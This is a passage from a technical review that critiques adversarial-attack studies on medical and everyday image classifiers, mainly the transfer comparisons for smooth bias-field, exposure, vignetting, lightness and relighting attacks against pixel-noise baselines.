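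Tian and colleagues ran their baselines with the default settings of Foolbox, a Python library of ready-made attacks. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) designed the library around the smallest perturbation that fools a network, which they consider the most comparable measure of robustness. Its attacks therefore tune their own settings to search for that minimum. The images they return have only just crossed the surrogate's decision boundary.

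Suppose noise in a certain direction changes ResNet50's output at a strength of 1 and DenseNet121's at 1.5. A search for the smallest noise that changes ResNet50's output stops just above 1, so the noise it finds is too weak to change DenseNet121's. Noise in the same direction with a fixed strength of 3 changes both.

Experimental results are consistent with this. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced the Carlini and Wagner attack, makes adversarial images transfer by raising a confidence setting, so that the surrogate misclassifies them by a wide margin. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that larger perturbations transferred more often. Its test used 1,000 images per attack, made on Inception v3 and tried on four other networks. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), which compares 18 image classifiers, FGSM transferred better with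 a larger budget, and the EAD attack transferred better at higher confidence.

The documentation for version 2, Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, settles what the defaults were:

- BIM and MIFGSM run a binary search, with 20 rounds by default, for the smallest budget that still works. The budget that a user enters only starts the search.
- FGSM raises the noise gradually and stops at the first misclassification. It tries 1,000 strengths between zero and the full intensity range, or about four for each grey level.
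- The Carlini and Wagner attack minimizes the size of the change anyway, and its confidence setting is 0.

An older edition of Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, for version 1.8, lists the same default search for BIM. The project page for version 2, *Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks*, warns that a returned image can lie so close to the decision boundary that, in rare cases, tiny numerical differences between runs cause the same network to classify it correctly on a second try. An image that can fail against its own surrogate is a poor candidate for fooling another network.

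Rauber and colleagues ask users to report the Foolbox version number, but Tian and colleagues do not. Tian and colleagues' baselines probably came from a version between 1.2 and 2.4. Version 3, a complete rewrite, came out before their preprint, and its documentation describes BIM differently, with a step size relative to a user-supplied budget. But its list of attacks contains neither the momentum attack nor the saliency map attack, and they used both. The momentum attack first arrived in version 1.2.0, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*. The estimate also fits AdvSBF's settings, a step size of 0.06 and 10 steps, which are the momentum attack's defaults in version 2.

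The documentation shows that Foolbox searched for the smallest successful noise by default, but not whether Tian and colleagues left that search on. Their stated budget of 0.1 complicates the question, because the default starting value for BIM and MIFGSM is 0.3. If they entered 0.1 as the budget and changed nothing else, the search would have overridden it. If they switched the search off, the noise could have used the full budget, which Foolbox's *FAQ* explains is a tenth of the intensity range, or about 25 grey levels. It would be surprising if noise that strong hardly ever transferred, so the near-zero rates fit better with the search having been left on. The budget matters little for FGSM, because even with its search capped at 0.1, it would still stop at the first strength that worked.

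The transfer comparison therefore most likely compared noise that stopped at the decision boundary with fields that continued past it. Tian and colleagues describe no search for the weakest successful field, and AdvSBF takes ten fixed steps. Its advantage may owe more to this difference in stopping than to smoothness. The same problem affects the white-box comparison, because an attack that can increase its noise until the network fails will reach 100% success almost by construction. The amount of noise it needed would be more informative than its success rate.

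The choice of baselines also favoured AdvSBF. Tian and colleagues mention translation-invariant attacks but did not include them among their five baselines, so momentum was the only one with a design suited to transfer. Cheng and colleagues did include translation-invariant attacks in their tests on retinal photographs, where noise transferred better than smooth exposure changes.

Rerunning BIM and MIFGSM at a fixed budget, with the search off, would show how well noise transfers between these three networks. Testing random smooth fields as strong as AdvSBF's would be just as useful, because Tian and colleagues compared AdvSBF only with noise attacks. A strong enough field could disturb any chest X-ray network, whichever surrogate the attacker used. If random fields also fooled DenseNet121 on about 14% of the images, then AdvSBF's search on ResNet50 would have added nothing to the transfer,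 and the errors would come from the networks' poor handling of uneven brightness. That result would be more worrying for a hospital, since the errors would not require an attacker.

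## The exposure attack on retinal photographs

Cheng and colleagues released their attack as a preprint in 2020. Like Tian's team, they started with a simple version that did not look natural. It multiplies each pixel of the photograph X by its own factor in an exposure map E, and searches for the map that raises the network's loss J the most:

$$\max_E\; J(\phi(X\odot E),\,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|E-1\|_p<\epsilon$$

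Here φ is the network and y is the correct grade. The constraint keeps the factors close to 1, but each pixel's factor can vary independently of its neighbours'. The altered photograph therefore looks grainy, especially in brighter tissue. *Can You Spot the Chameleon?* (2020), which attacks programs that find the object common to a group of photographs, also reports that adjusting exposure pixel by pixel gives a speckled look.

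### BEF: fusing brighter and darker copies

Photographers sometimes take the same picture at several exposures, which they call bracketing, and merge the best parts of each. The first of the two exposure attacks, bracketed exposure fusion (BEF), imitates this with a single photograph. It makes N copies,

$$X_i = X\cdot 2^{e_i},\qquad -\lambda\le e_i\le\lambda,$$

so a copy with e = 1 is twice as bright as the original and one with e = −1 is half as bright. The attack then blends the copies using weights that add up to 1 at every position, and tunes the weights to make the network fail.

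Blending the pixels directly would bring the grain back, so BEF blends the copies inside a Laplacian pyramid, which separates an image into layers of fine and coarse detail. To build the pyramid, a program blurs the image and shrinks it to half its width, then enlarges the small version and subtracts it from the original. This leaves the fine detail, which is positive where a pixel is brighter than its surroundings, negative where it is darker and close to zero in flat areas. Repeating the procedure on the small version gives a layer of coarser detail. A three-level pyramid therefore has two layers of detail and a blurred base that is a quarter as wide as the photograph and holds the overall brightness. Enlarging the layers and adding them up restores the photograph.

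Each level l has its own weights W, and the altered photograph is

$$X^e=\mathcal{L}^{-1}\Big(\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_i^l\odot\hat X_i^l\Big\}_{l=1}^{L}\Big)$$

where X̂ᵢˡ is level l of copy i, L is the number of levels and 𝓛⁻¹ means rebuilding an image from its pyramid.

Consider a pixel with a value of 120 whose blurred surroundings have a value of 100. A two-level pyramid stores it as a base of 100 and a detail of +20. Suppose there are three copies, with e = −1, 0 and 1, and the attack has arrived at these weights:

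| | Darker copy | Unchanged copy | Brighter copy | Fused value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50 | 100 | 200 | |
| Weight on base | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 115 |
| Detail | 10 | 20 | 40 | |
| Weight on detail | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 16 |

The attack raises the base by 15% and cuts the detail by 20%, so the pixel's new value is 115 + 16 = 131. Suppose a neighbouring pixel has a value of 95, with the same base and a detail of −5, and the attack strengthens its detail by 20%. Its new value is 115 − 6 = 109. Both pixels are brighter than before, and the first is still brighter than the second. If the plain multiplicative attack applied the same factors of 0.8 and 1.2 to the pixels themselves, they would become 96 and 114, and the second would be brighter. Many such reversals across the photograph look like noise.

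Each copy is a multiple of the same photograph, so the N weights at any position have the same effect as a single factor, the sum of W × 2ᵉ over the copies (unless the brightest copies are clipped at white). BEF therefore multiplies each level of the pyramid by its own map of factors. With only one level, BEF is the same as the plain multiplicative attack.

BEF is also much less smooth than AdvSBF, the polynomial attack on chest X-rays. For a greyscale image of 224 × 224 pixels, a three-level pyramid has 50,176 + 12,544 + 3,136 = 65,856 factors. That is more than the number of pixels in the image and about a thousand times the number of coefficients in AdvSBF's polynomial. Even the base can change over about four pixels, whereas a real bias field changes over a large part of the image. The pyramid suppresses noise mainly because flat areas contain almost no fine detail for the attack to scale.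 The √(d/m) rule assumes that the attacker has few independent settings, so it gives no reason to expect BEF to be as weak as AdvSBF when the attacker has full access to the network.

### CBEF: replacing the weights with kernels

The convolutional version (CBEF) replaces each weight with a kernel, a small grid of weights that covers a position and its neighbours. With a 3 × 3 kernel, each fused value is computed from nine positions in every copy. CBEF tunes a separate kernel for every position, whereas a layer of a convolutional network slides one kernel across the whole image. The weights in all the kernels for one position again add up to 1. Cheng and colleagues introduced the kernels because BEF transferred poorly, and they suspected that single weights were too simple to produce patterns that fool several networks.

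Suppose a pixel in a flat area has a detail of zero and its neighbour has a detail of +20. BEF cannot change the first pixel's detail, since any factor times zero is zero. CBEF can raise it to 5 by giving the neighbour a weight of 0.25. CBEF can therefore blur the photograph, sharpen it or move parts of it. A kernel with all its weight on one neighbour shifts the content by one position, which is about four pixels of the photograph in the base of a three-level pyramid. Since uneven exposure cannot do any of this, CBEF is not a purely photometric perturbation, and its results are only partly evidence about brightness.

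Both attacks repeatedly move their weights by a fixed step α along the sign of the gradient. Neither has an equivalent of the noise budget. The size of the change depends on α, the spread of the copies and the number of steps, but the preprint gives values only for α.

The printed update also cannot be the whole procedure. In BEF, the copies differ only by positive factors, so the gradients of all the weights at one position have the same sign, and each step moves those weights by the same amount. The preprint starts every copy with the same identity kernel. If the program rescaled the weights to add up to 1 after each step, it would undo the step, and the attack would never change the image. The program presumably computes the gradient through the rescaling, which would raise the weights of some copies and lower those of others.

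Equal starting weights would also make the photograph 17% too bright before the search began, because copies at half, normal and double brightness average 1.17 times the original. SSIM would barely fall, since brightening a whole image by 17% without clipping still gives a score of about 0.98.

### The experiment

The photographs come from EyePACS, a large public collection used in a 2015 Kaggle competition. They are labelled 0 (no retinopathy), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) or 4 (proliferative, the most advanced stage). Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned three networks pretrained on ImageNet (ResNet50, MobileNet and EfficientNet) on these photographs. They compared BEF and CBEF with six noise attacks (FGSM, IFGSM, MIFGSM and the translation-invariant version of each). The preprint does not report the networks' accuracy on unaltered photographs, the number of test images or the definition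 of success.

Cheng's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial attacks and defenses for visual signals* (2023), still describes the two attacks as the preprint does. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) then published a revised version in a journal as *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery Grading*, with an abstract dated 2024. The abstract lists the same three networks but gives no success rates and no longer mentions BEF or CBEF. It attributes both high image quality and successful transfer to one method, while in the preprint BEF has the better SSIM and CBEF the better transfer. The detailed figures come from the preprint, and the revision may have changed them.

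With full access to the network, BEF succeeded on 98.1% to 99.7% of the photographs and CBEF on 99.6% to 100%. The four iterative noise attacks all reached 100%. AdvSBF, which uses far smoother fields, succeeded on less than 40% of chest X-rays, but the comparison is loose because the images and networks differ.

To compare image quality, the experimenters attacked ResNet50 with noise budgets from 16 to 64 grey levels and exposure step sizes from 0.005 to 0.1. BEF's SSIM never fell below 0.97, while the best scores were 0.95 for the noise attacks and 0.7 for CBEF. These figures must be averages, because one BEF image scored 0.958 and one CBEF image scored 0.76. On BRISQUE, which does not use the original photograph, both exposure attacks scored about 20, better than every noise attack.

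Cheng and colleagues attribute CBEF's low SSIM mainly to its tendency to mislead the network by overexposing photographs. They conclude that networks that grade retinopathy are sensitive to changes in exposure and to low contrast. That explanation fits the results, but the kernels may also have blurred the photographs, and overexposure may have removed the signs of disease.

### Transfer between the three networks

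In the transfer test, the noise attacks had a budget of 32 grey levels. BEF and CBEF used a step size of 0.01 and a three-level pyramid, and CBEF's kernels were 3 × 3. The table gives success rates in per cent and also includes BEF without a pyramid, from a separate experiment.

| Surrogate → target | FGSM | Best noise attack | BEF, no pyramid | BEF | CBEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → MobileNet | 13.6 | 62.9 (TIIFGSM) | 45.2 | 9.5 | 84.6 |
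| ResNet50 → EfficientNet | 14.8 | 20.9 (TIMIFGSM) | 45.7 | 10.9 | 81.8 |
| MobileNet → ResNet50 | 7.7 | 47.4 (IFGSM) | 46.2 | 7.8 | 37.0 |
| MobileNet → EfficientNet | 11.7 | 21.6 (IFGSM) | 65.7 | 8.1 | 82.9 |
| EfficientNet → ResNet50 | 7.5 | 54.7 (IFGSM) | 64.0 | 9.1 | 24.9 |
| EfficientNet → MobileNet | 10.2 | 32.2 (TIIFGSM) | 80.9 | 8.7 | 47.1 |

CBEF beats the best noise attack in four of the six pairs, often by a wide margin, but loses in both pairs with ResNet50 as the target. BEF is far behind the best noise attack in every pair.

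The success of the translation-invariant attacks also depends on the target. These attacks blur the gradient of IFGSM, which makes the noise coarser. Against MobileNet, blurring raised the success rate from 14.3% to 62.9% with ResNet50 as the surrogate and from 21.9% to 32.2% with EfficientNet. Against ResNet50, it lowered the success rate from 47.4% to 15.8% with MobileNet as the surrogate and from 54.7% to 14.4% with EfficientNet. At least in this experiment, ResNet50 seems to be vulnerable to fine noise and fairly resistant to coarser changes, so the choice of target can determine which kind of attack appears to transfer better.

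Cheng and colleagues chose these settings to give the images similar quality, but by SSIM, BEF changed the images much less. In one of their examples, BEF scores 0.958, translation-invariant iterative noise 0.807, plain iterative noise 0.686 and CBEF 0.668. BEF could have been made stronger, since its SSIM stayed at 0.97 or above even at ten times the step size used in the transfer test. It is unclear whether a stronger BEF would have transferred better.

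### A floor of errors

FGSM's results suggest that BEF's transfer rates may not reflect any transfer. Computed on ResNet50, FGSM fooled ResNet50 itself on 11.0% of the photographs, MobileNet on 13.6% and EfficientNet on 14.8%. If the direction of the gradient had caused the errors, ResNet50 should have made the most, since the gradient was its own. More likely, each network gets some photographs wrong under almost any disturbance. FGSM's low success rate on ResNet50 is surprising, because its white-box success rate on everyday photographs was 72.3% in experiments by Dong, Liao and colleagues. A single step of 32 grey levels may be too long.

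Four attacks were run against ResNet50 using images made on each of the two other networks: FGSM, its translation-invariant version, BEF with three levels and BEF with five levels. Seven of the eight success rates lie between 7.4% and 7.8%, and the other is 9.1%. Strong pixel noise and mild changes in exposure have little in common, so this agreement suggests that ResNet50 misclassified mostly the same photographs each time.

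Some of those photographs may have been borderline cases, which any slight change could tip into another grade. ResNet50 may also have misgraded some of them before the attack, if the success rate counts every wrong answer. Testing the networks on the unaltered photographs would distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the surrogate's gradient contributes little to BEF's success against MobileNet and EfficientNet. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, BEF's success rates were 9.5% against MobileNet and 10.9% against EfficientNet, only about three percentage points above the lowest rates that any attack produced against those networks, 6.6% and 7.4%.

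Many of the noise attacks also transferred poorly. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, IFGSM and MIFGSM fooled the other two networks on 14.0% to 15.2% of the photographs, about the same as FGSM. Only the translation-invariant versions were clearly more successful, mainly against MobileNet. Comparing BEF with plain noise from ResNet50 therefore mostly means comparing two attacks that transfer poorly.

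### What the pyramid and the kernels change

BEF without a pyramid transferred from ResNet50 at 45.2% and 45.7%, but a three-level pyramid cut these rates to 9.5% and 10.9%. Its success rate against ResNet50 itself fell only from 100% to 98.6%. The other surrogates show the same pattern, with the steepest drop from 80.9% to 8.7%.

In Cheng and colleagues' results, BEF without a pyramid, which is essentially the plain multiplicative attack, beats the best noise attack in four of the six pairs. It also beats CBEF whenever EfficientNet is the surrogate. These results contradict their claim that the plain multiplicative attack hardly transfers. Multiplying pixels instead of adding to them evidently does not prevent transfer, but adding the pyramid reduces it.

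This could mean that smooth changes transfer badly, but the changes may also be smaller. With a pyramid, the same step in a weight often alters the photograph less, because much of the detail is close to zero and the enlarged base averages out differences between neighbouring positions. White-box success rates would not show whether the changes are smaller, because they include attacks that only just fool the surrogate, which tend to transfer poorly. The preprint gives the SSIM for only one example of the plain multiplicative attack, with no average for BEF without a pyramid and no measurement of how much either version changes the photographs. Comparing the two versions with changes of equal L2 norm would show how much of the drop in transfer is due to smoothness.

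Using five levels weakened BEF further with full access, to 94.6% against ResNet50, 96.2% against MobileNet and 84.2% against EfficientNet. Its six transfer rates barely changed, staying between 6.6% and 10.7%, as they would if they were already at a floor.

CBEF's results depend on its settings in a less orderly way:

| Surrogate → target | No pyramid, 3 × 3 | 3 levels, 3 × 3 | 5 levels, 3 × 3 | 3 levels, 5 × 5 |
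|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 → MobileNet | 31.2 | 84.6 | 25.2 | 36.5 |
| ResNet50 → EfficientNet | 29.3 | 81.8 | 29.7 | 37.3 |
| MobileNet → ResNet50 | 33.8 | 37.0 | 38.6 | 28.4 |
| MobileNet → EfficientNet | 33.1 | 82.9 | 59.7 | 62.2 |
| EfficientNet → ResNet50 | 56.7 | 24.9 | 50.3 | 15.7 |
| EfficientNet → MobileNet | 76.3 | 47.1 | 28.3 | 32.0 |

With three levels, a 3 × 3 kernel transfers best in all six pairs, ahead of both the 5 × 5 kernel and the single weights of BEF. The best number of levels varies by pair. Three levels transfer best in only three pairs, including both with ResNet50 as the surrogate, and worst from EfficientNet to ResNet50.

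Without a pyramid, replacing single weights with 3 × 3 kernels lowered transfer in every pair. The pyramid alone also lowered transfer, but the two together produced the highest transfer rates in the study. Cheng and colleagues conclude that both settings matter but do not explain why combining them reverses the effect.

Overexposure is a plausible explanation. If this combination made the photographs much brighter than the others did, many networks might fail on them, whichever surrogate the attack had used. EfficientNet's results fit this, since it failed on 81.8% of the photographs made with ResNet50 and 82.9% of those made with MobileNet. MobileNet's results fit less well, because it failed on 84.6% of the photographs made with ResNet50 but only 47.1% of those made with EfficientNet. The average brightness at each setting would help test this explanation, but the preprint gives only success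 rates for these runs.

CBEF's best figures also came from a version chosen after the results were known. The transfer test ran the noise attacks at only one budget, while the experiment covered several versions of CBEF and the main comparison used the one that transferred best from ResNet50. With five levels instead of three, CBEF would have fooled MobileNet on 25.2% of the photographs, well below the 62.9% for translation-invariant noise. An outsider attacking a clinic's network could not compare versions on it beforehand and would have to guess the number of levels.

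## Whether smooth attacks transfer better than noise

On chest X-rays, AdvSBF fooled two networks other than its surrogate on 7.6% and 14.1% of images, while the best noise attack fooled them on about 1% or less. On retinal photographs, BEF's success rate was 7.8% to 10.9%, and the best noise attack's was 20.9% to 62.9%. The two smooth attacks therefore transferred about equally well, but the noise attacks' success rates were at least roughly twenty times higher on retinal photographs than on chest X-rays.

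The X-ray study's noise attacks may have been too weak, or the changes being compared may have differed in size. Some of the counted errors may also be ones a network would make under any disturbance. If none of this explains the results, different networks may share a real weakness to shading. CBEF transferred far better than BEF, but it does more than change brightness, so its advantage may need a separate explanation.

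### How well noise transfers between medical networks

The near-zero noise rates on X-rays look odd compared with other measurements from the same period. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) used 112,120 chest X-rays, 327,680 patches of lymph-node tissue, and 88,702 retinal photographs from the same Kaggle competition as Cheng's team. They trained Inception v3 and DenseNet121 networks and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. They limited the noise to about 2.5 grey levels, the largest amount that still looked subtle to them in all three kinds of image.

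They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network rates a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5, but an attack can push the AUC lower, reaching 0 if it reverses every comparison. The table shows the effect of noise computed on a surrogate, averaged over both attacks. "Pre-trained" means that the surrogate and target both started from weights learned on ImageNet, and "random start" means that neither did.

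| | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random start, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Pre-training made the retinal and X-ray networks more accurate and easier to fool with attacks built on a surrogate, but it did neither for the tissue networks. Bortsova and colleagues suspect that pre-trained networks keep some features from ImageNet, which would bring their decision boundaries closer together.

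Tian's team fine-tuned all their pre-trained networks on one collection of X-rays, which ought to favour transfer. Under similar conditions, noise of 2.5 grey levels reduced Bortsova's X-ray networks to chance performance, even when it was transferred between different designs. The two results can't be compared directly, because an AUC can't be converted into a success rate, and the X-rays and one of the designs were different. Still, it is hard to believe that properly set noise would change only one answer in 548.

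How well noise transfers depends heavily on its size. With randomly initialised X-ray networks, PGD lowered the AUC from 0.75 to 0.65 at 1.3 grey levels, 0.57 at 2.5 and 0.45 at 7.7. Bortsova and colleagues also cite white-box work in which medical networks failed under far smaller noise than networks for everyday photographs. By default, Tian's software searched for the smallest noise that fools the surrogate. On a medical network, that search would therefore stop at especially small noise, which would transfer poorly.

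Training data also affects transfer, at least when an outsider attacks through a surrogate. Attacks on retinal classifiers weakened when the surrogate learned from a separate set of photographs of the same size. The AUC under attack rose from 0.44 to 0.56 when the surrogate and target shared a design, and from 0.55 to 0.66 when their designs differed. Halving the surrogate's data raised these figures to 0.75 and 0.80. For X-rays, with different designs, the AUC rose only from 0.64 to 0.65 with separate data and to 0.69 with half as much. Pre-trained retinal networks remained vulnerable even when they learned from a tenth of the usual data, with their AUC falling from 0.88 to 0.45 under noise from a different design trained on separate data. The AUC of randomly initialized networks barely changed, but it was only 0.61 before the attack.

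In both the X-ray and the retinal attack studies, the surrogate and target models were trained on images from the same collection. The reported transfer rates may therefore overstate how well both smooth and noisy attacks would work for an outsider targeting a hospital model trained on private data.

### Errors that need no surrogate

Bortsova and colleagues ran a control that both attack studies lack. They moved each noise pattern's values to random pixels, which keeps the amount of noise but removes the arrangement designed to mislead the network. At 2.5 grey levels, the shuffled noise had almost no effect. At 7.7, FGSM noise lowered the AUC of randomly initialized retinal networks from 0.86 to 0.33, while the shuffled version lowered it to 0.73. About a quarter of the drop therefore came from image corruption alone.

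Cheng's team used noise of 32 grey levels, four times as much, so their transfer rates more plausibly include a baseline of such errors.

More recent studies have the same difficulty. *LatAtk* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a noise attack for medical images that confines the noise to the lesion. A generator network produces the noise in one pass. It is trained to disrupt the surrogate's class activation map, which marks the regions that contribute to a prediction, while preserving the image's fine texture. The idea is that different networks rely on the same lesion, so an attack that disrupts the lesion's influence on one network should also work on others.

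They tested it on skin lesions and retinal photographs with four networks, which gives twelve pairs of different surrogate and target. These are the average success rates when the networks had to choose among seven skin diagnoses or five retinal grades:

| | Skin lesions | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.0% | 78.2% |
| MIFGSM | 35.4% | 73.2% |
| SMIA, an earlier medical attack | 20.1% | 84.2% |
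| LatAtk | 56.9% | 90.0% |
| Error rate without attack | 8.9–12.9% | 12.8–18.3% |

LatAtk has a large lead on skin lesions, although its average fell to 37.4% with only two classes, benign and malignant. It succeeded less often when it could alter the whole image instead of only the lesion. Restricting an attack to part of the image would normally weaken it, so this gives some support to the idea that networks share a dependence on the lesion.

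The results for the weaker attacks are harder to interpret. The success formula requires that the surrogate classified the image correctly before the attack, but not that the target did. The target's ordinary errors can therefore count as successes, and they could make up much of FGSM's 19%. VMI-FGSM, a refinement of the momentum attack, fooled ResNet50 on exactly 57.81% of the skin images whether the surrogate was VGG16, DenseNet or Inception v3. Either the table contains a mistake or the choice of surrogate made no difference.

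Li and colleagues also give the noise limit as 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another, which would mean 2.5 or 25 grey levels on a scale from 0 to 1. Their FGSM attack fooled retinal networks 52% to 93% of the time, while Cheng's, with 32 grey levels, succeeded 7.5% to 14.8% of the time. Success rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (April 2026) argued in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that the success rate is a poor measure on its own. They ran seven noise attacks at five budgets on four medical image collections, using four convolutional networks and three vision transformers (networks that compare patches across the whole image). Raising the budget from 2 to 32 grey levels increased the transfer rate only from 75.5% to 79.0% for the convolutional networks, while the rate for the transformers stayed between 91.4% and 92.8%. Over all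 3,500 combinations, success had almost no correlation with SSIM (−0.11) or with the L2 size of the change (0.03).

They read this as evidence that an attack's success and the size of the change it makes are separate properties, but ordinary classification errors explain the result better. Their networks had ImageNet weights and no fine-tuning on medical images, so the networks would get most medical images wrong even without an attack. They counted every wrong answer as a success and gave no error rate without an attack. Ordinary errors would also explain why six quite different attacks all transferred at between 80.5% and 81.4%.

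The exception was an ensemble attack, which combines the gradients of several surrogates and reached 92.3%. But it used all the networks in one family and was then tested on that same family, so it probably included the target's own gradient. Curl and colleagues are right that a success rate should be reported with other figures, and the first of these should be the error rate on unaltered images.

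### Vignetting and lightness

Photometric attacks on everyday photographs give cleaner comparisons with noise. *AVA* (Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2021), which has the same lead author as AdvSBF, imitates vignetting, the darkening towards the corners that a lens causes. Like a bias field, vignetting multiplies each pixel by a factor that varies across the image.

Their first version adjusts only four numbers in a physical model of the camera: the focal length, the strength of the geometric darkening and two angles of tilt. The second also lets the geometric darkening vary from pixel to pixel, with a penalty that keeps it near the physical model in the middle of the picture but not in the outer region. They computed both versions on ResNet50 and tested the resulting images on EfficientNet, DenseNet121 and MobileNet.

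| Attack | White-box, on ResNet50 | Transfer to the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Vignetting, four parameters | 9.4% | 3.3–4.1% |
| Vignetting, freely tuned field | 96.8% | 20.3–24.0% |
| MIFGSM | 99.8% | 12.8–16.5% |
| TIMIFGSM | 96.2% | 5.5–9.1% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 0.1–0.8% |

These are the tabulated results. The paper's text gives different transfer rates for the free field, 37% to 41%, and does not explain the difference.

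The realistic, smooth version was weak against its own surrogate and weaker against other networks. The free field transferred better than momentum noise in eleven of the twelve pairs of networks, but only by giving up smoothness. As with BEF's pyramid, the attack seems to be weakened by the smoothness requirement rather than by multiplying the image.

In the bottom row of the table, Carlini and Wagner's attack always fooled the surrogate but almost never transferred. Tian's X-ray baselines show the same pattern, which fits the suspicion that they stopped at the smallest noise that fooled the surrogate.

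The vignetting attack also stops once it fools the surrogate, yet the free field transferred for about a fifth of the images. Its steps are much coarser than those of a search for the minimum change, so it may overshoot the decision boundary by more. Stopping early probably matters less than how closely the attack then trims the change to the minimum.

*ALA* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) changes only the lightness of a photograph. It adjusts a tone curve of 64 straight segments, which maps each lightness value to a new one, so all pixels of equal lightness change together, wherever they are. The curve has about as few parameters as AdvSBF's polynomial, but it doesn't produce a smooth field in AdvSBF's sense, because one pixel can get lighter while a neighbour of different lightness gets darker.

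They set the momentum attack, MIFGSM, to 4 grey levels so that its images would have similar quality. They also ran PGD at 2 grey levels. With ResNet50 as the surrogate, the success rates were:

| Attack | ResNet50 (white-box) | DenseNet121 | VGG19 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 97.5% | 28.6% | 44.1% | 43.4% |
| MIFGSM | 95.7% | 35.2% | 29.8% | 32.0% |
| PGD | 92.9% | 6.4% | 4.8% | 6.8% |

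Over all twelve pairs, lightness averages 32.8%, momentum noise 32.0% and PGD 5.4%. Lightness transfers about six times as well as PGD, but only about as well as momentum noise, which was designed for transfer. So the advantage of lightness over noise depends heavily on which noise attack it is compared with.

Which attack transfers better also depends on the target model. Lightness beat momentum noise in every pair with VGG19 or MobileNet as the target, lost every pair with DenseNet121, and lost two of three with ResNet50. CBEF was also weakest against ResNet50 on retinal photographs, so in a study with only two or three targets, either smooth attacks or noise can transfer better, depending on which targets are chosen.

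Huang and colleagues also switched the parts of their attack on and off. They measured the visible difference from the original with LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a neural network; 0 means identical. With ResNet50 as the surrogate and VGG19 as the target:

| Version of the attack | White-box | Transfer | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone curve must keep rising, narrow range | 73.7% | 14.9% | 0.041 |
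| Tone curve must keep rising | 84.3% | 24.4% | 0.072 |
| The same, from a random starting curve | 85.6% | 30.3% | 0.097 |
| Free curve and random start, with limits for naturalness | 97.5% | 44.1% | 0.124 |
| Free curve and random start, no limits | 99.0% | 64.0% | 0.195 |

Transfer keeps rising as the visible change grows, even where the white-box rate is already near its maximum. Comparing attacks of unequal size therefore gives little evidence about how the kind of change affects transfer. The "similar quality" comparison is also loosely matched here, since momentum noise had an LPIPS of only 0.051.

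The random start raised transfer by six points but white-box success by only about one, although a random curve contains no information about the surrogate. Part of the apparent transfer may come from networks performing poorly under unfamiliar lighting.

None of these attacks uses convolution, yet two of them match or beat momentum noise, so CBEF's kernels are not necessary for good transfer. They are not sufficient either, because they reduced transfer when used without a pyramid. Overexposure remains the likelier reason for CBEF's success.

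### Do networks share a weakness to lighting?

Neither medical attack study compared its smooth changes with random ones. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) made that comparison for faces in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*. They described the light on a face with nine numbers, which can produce only broad shading, and adjusted these to make the recognition network FaceNet stop matching the face to other pictures of the same person. They then tried the relit faces on two other networks, ArcFace and CosFace, and compared the results with those from random relighting.

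They left out noise attacks as an unfair comparison, because noise can change every pixel separately. The results, from a public collection of celebrity photographs, are AUCs for telling whether two pictures show the same person:

| | FaceNet (surrogate) | ArcFace | CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original light | 0.997 | 0.946 | 0.961 |
| Random, limit 0.4 | 0.993 | 0.926 | 0.942 |
| Searched, limit 0.4 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.849 |
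| Random, limit 0.8 | 0.951 | 0.877 | 0.884 |
| Searched, limit 0.8 | 0.725 | 0.730 | 0.733 |

At a limit of 0.4, the search lowered the scores of ArcFace and CosFace about as much as FaceNet's, by roughly a tenth of a point each. This drop was five or six times as large as the one random light caused.

The random-light control is a little weak, because random values spread evenly within a limit are usually well below it, while the search can push all nine numbers to the limit. The table allows a fairer comparison between random light with a limit of 0.8 and searched light with a limit of 0.4. The random light typically changes each number by about 0.46, which is more than the searched light can, yet the searched light did more damage to both targets. This suggests that the three networks share a weakness to particular directions of light, unless the relighting software explains the difference,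 since the random faces may have gone through another program.

This is the best evidence that a smooth change can transfer because of its own properties. But the evidence comes from faces, where the direction of the light alters the shadows of the nose and brow. An X-ray has no such structure for a bias field to alter, so the result makes it plausible that medical networks share a weakness but doesn't show that they do.

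*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) compares photometric changes with noise as attacks on networks that turn camera images into the movements of a surgical robot. The robot either lifted a piece of foam from a soft tissue model, to imitate the removal of dead tissue, or pushed a needle through the tissue model. The researchers tested three control networks, ACT, Diffusion Policy and π₀, with ten trials per condition.

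The photometric attack uses a small network trained to alter each frame, with a penalty for departing from a simple change in brightness, contrast or gamma (the curvature of the tone scale). It was compared with PGD, recomputed for every frame, and with a single fixed noise pattern for all frames. Without an attack, the three networks succeeded in 70% to 90% of foam trials and 50% to 70% of needle trials. When the aim was only to disrupt the robot, PGD and the photometric attack each reduced all of these success rates to zero. Success rates under the fixed pattern ranged from 0% to 60%, and random noise had little effect.

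In this white-box test the smoother attack was no weaker than PGD, but it was often more visible. On the foam task its SSIM was 0.68 to 0.81, against 0.96 or 0.97 for PGD. On the needle task its SSIM was slightly higher than PGD's with two of the three networks.

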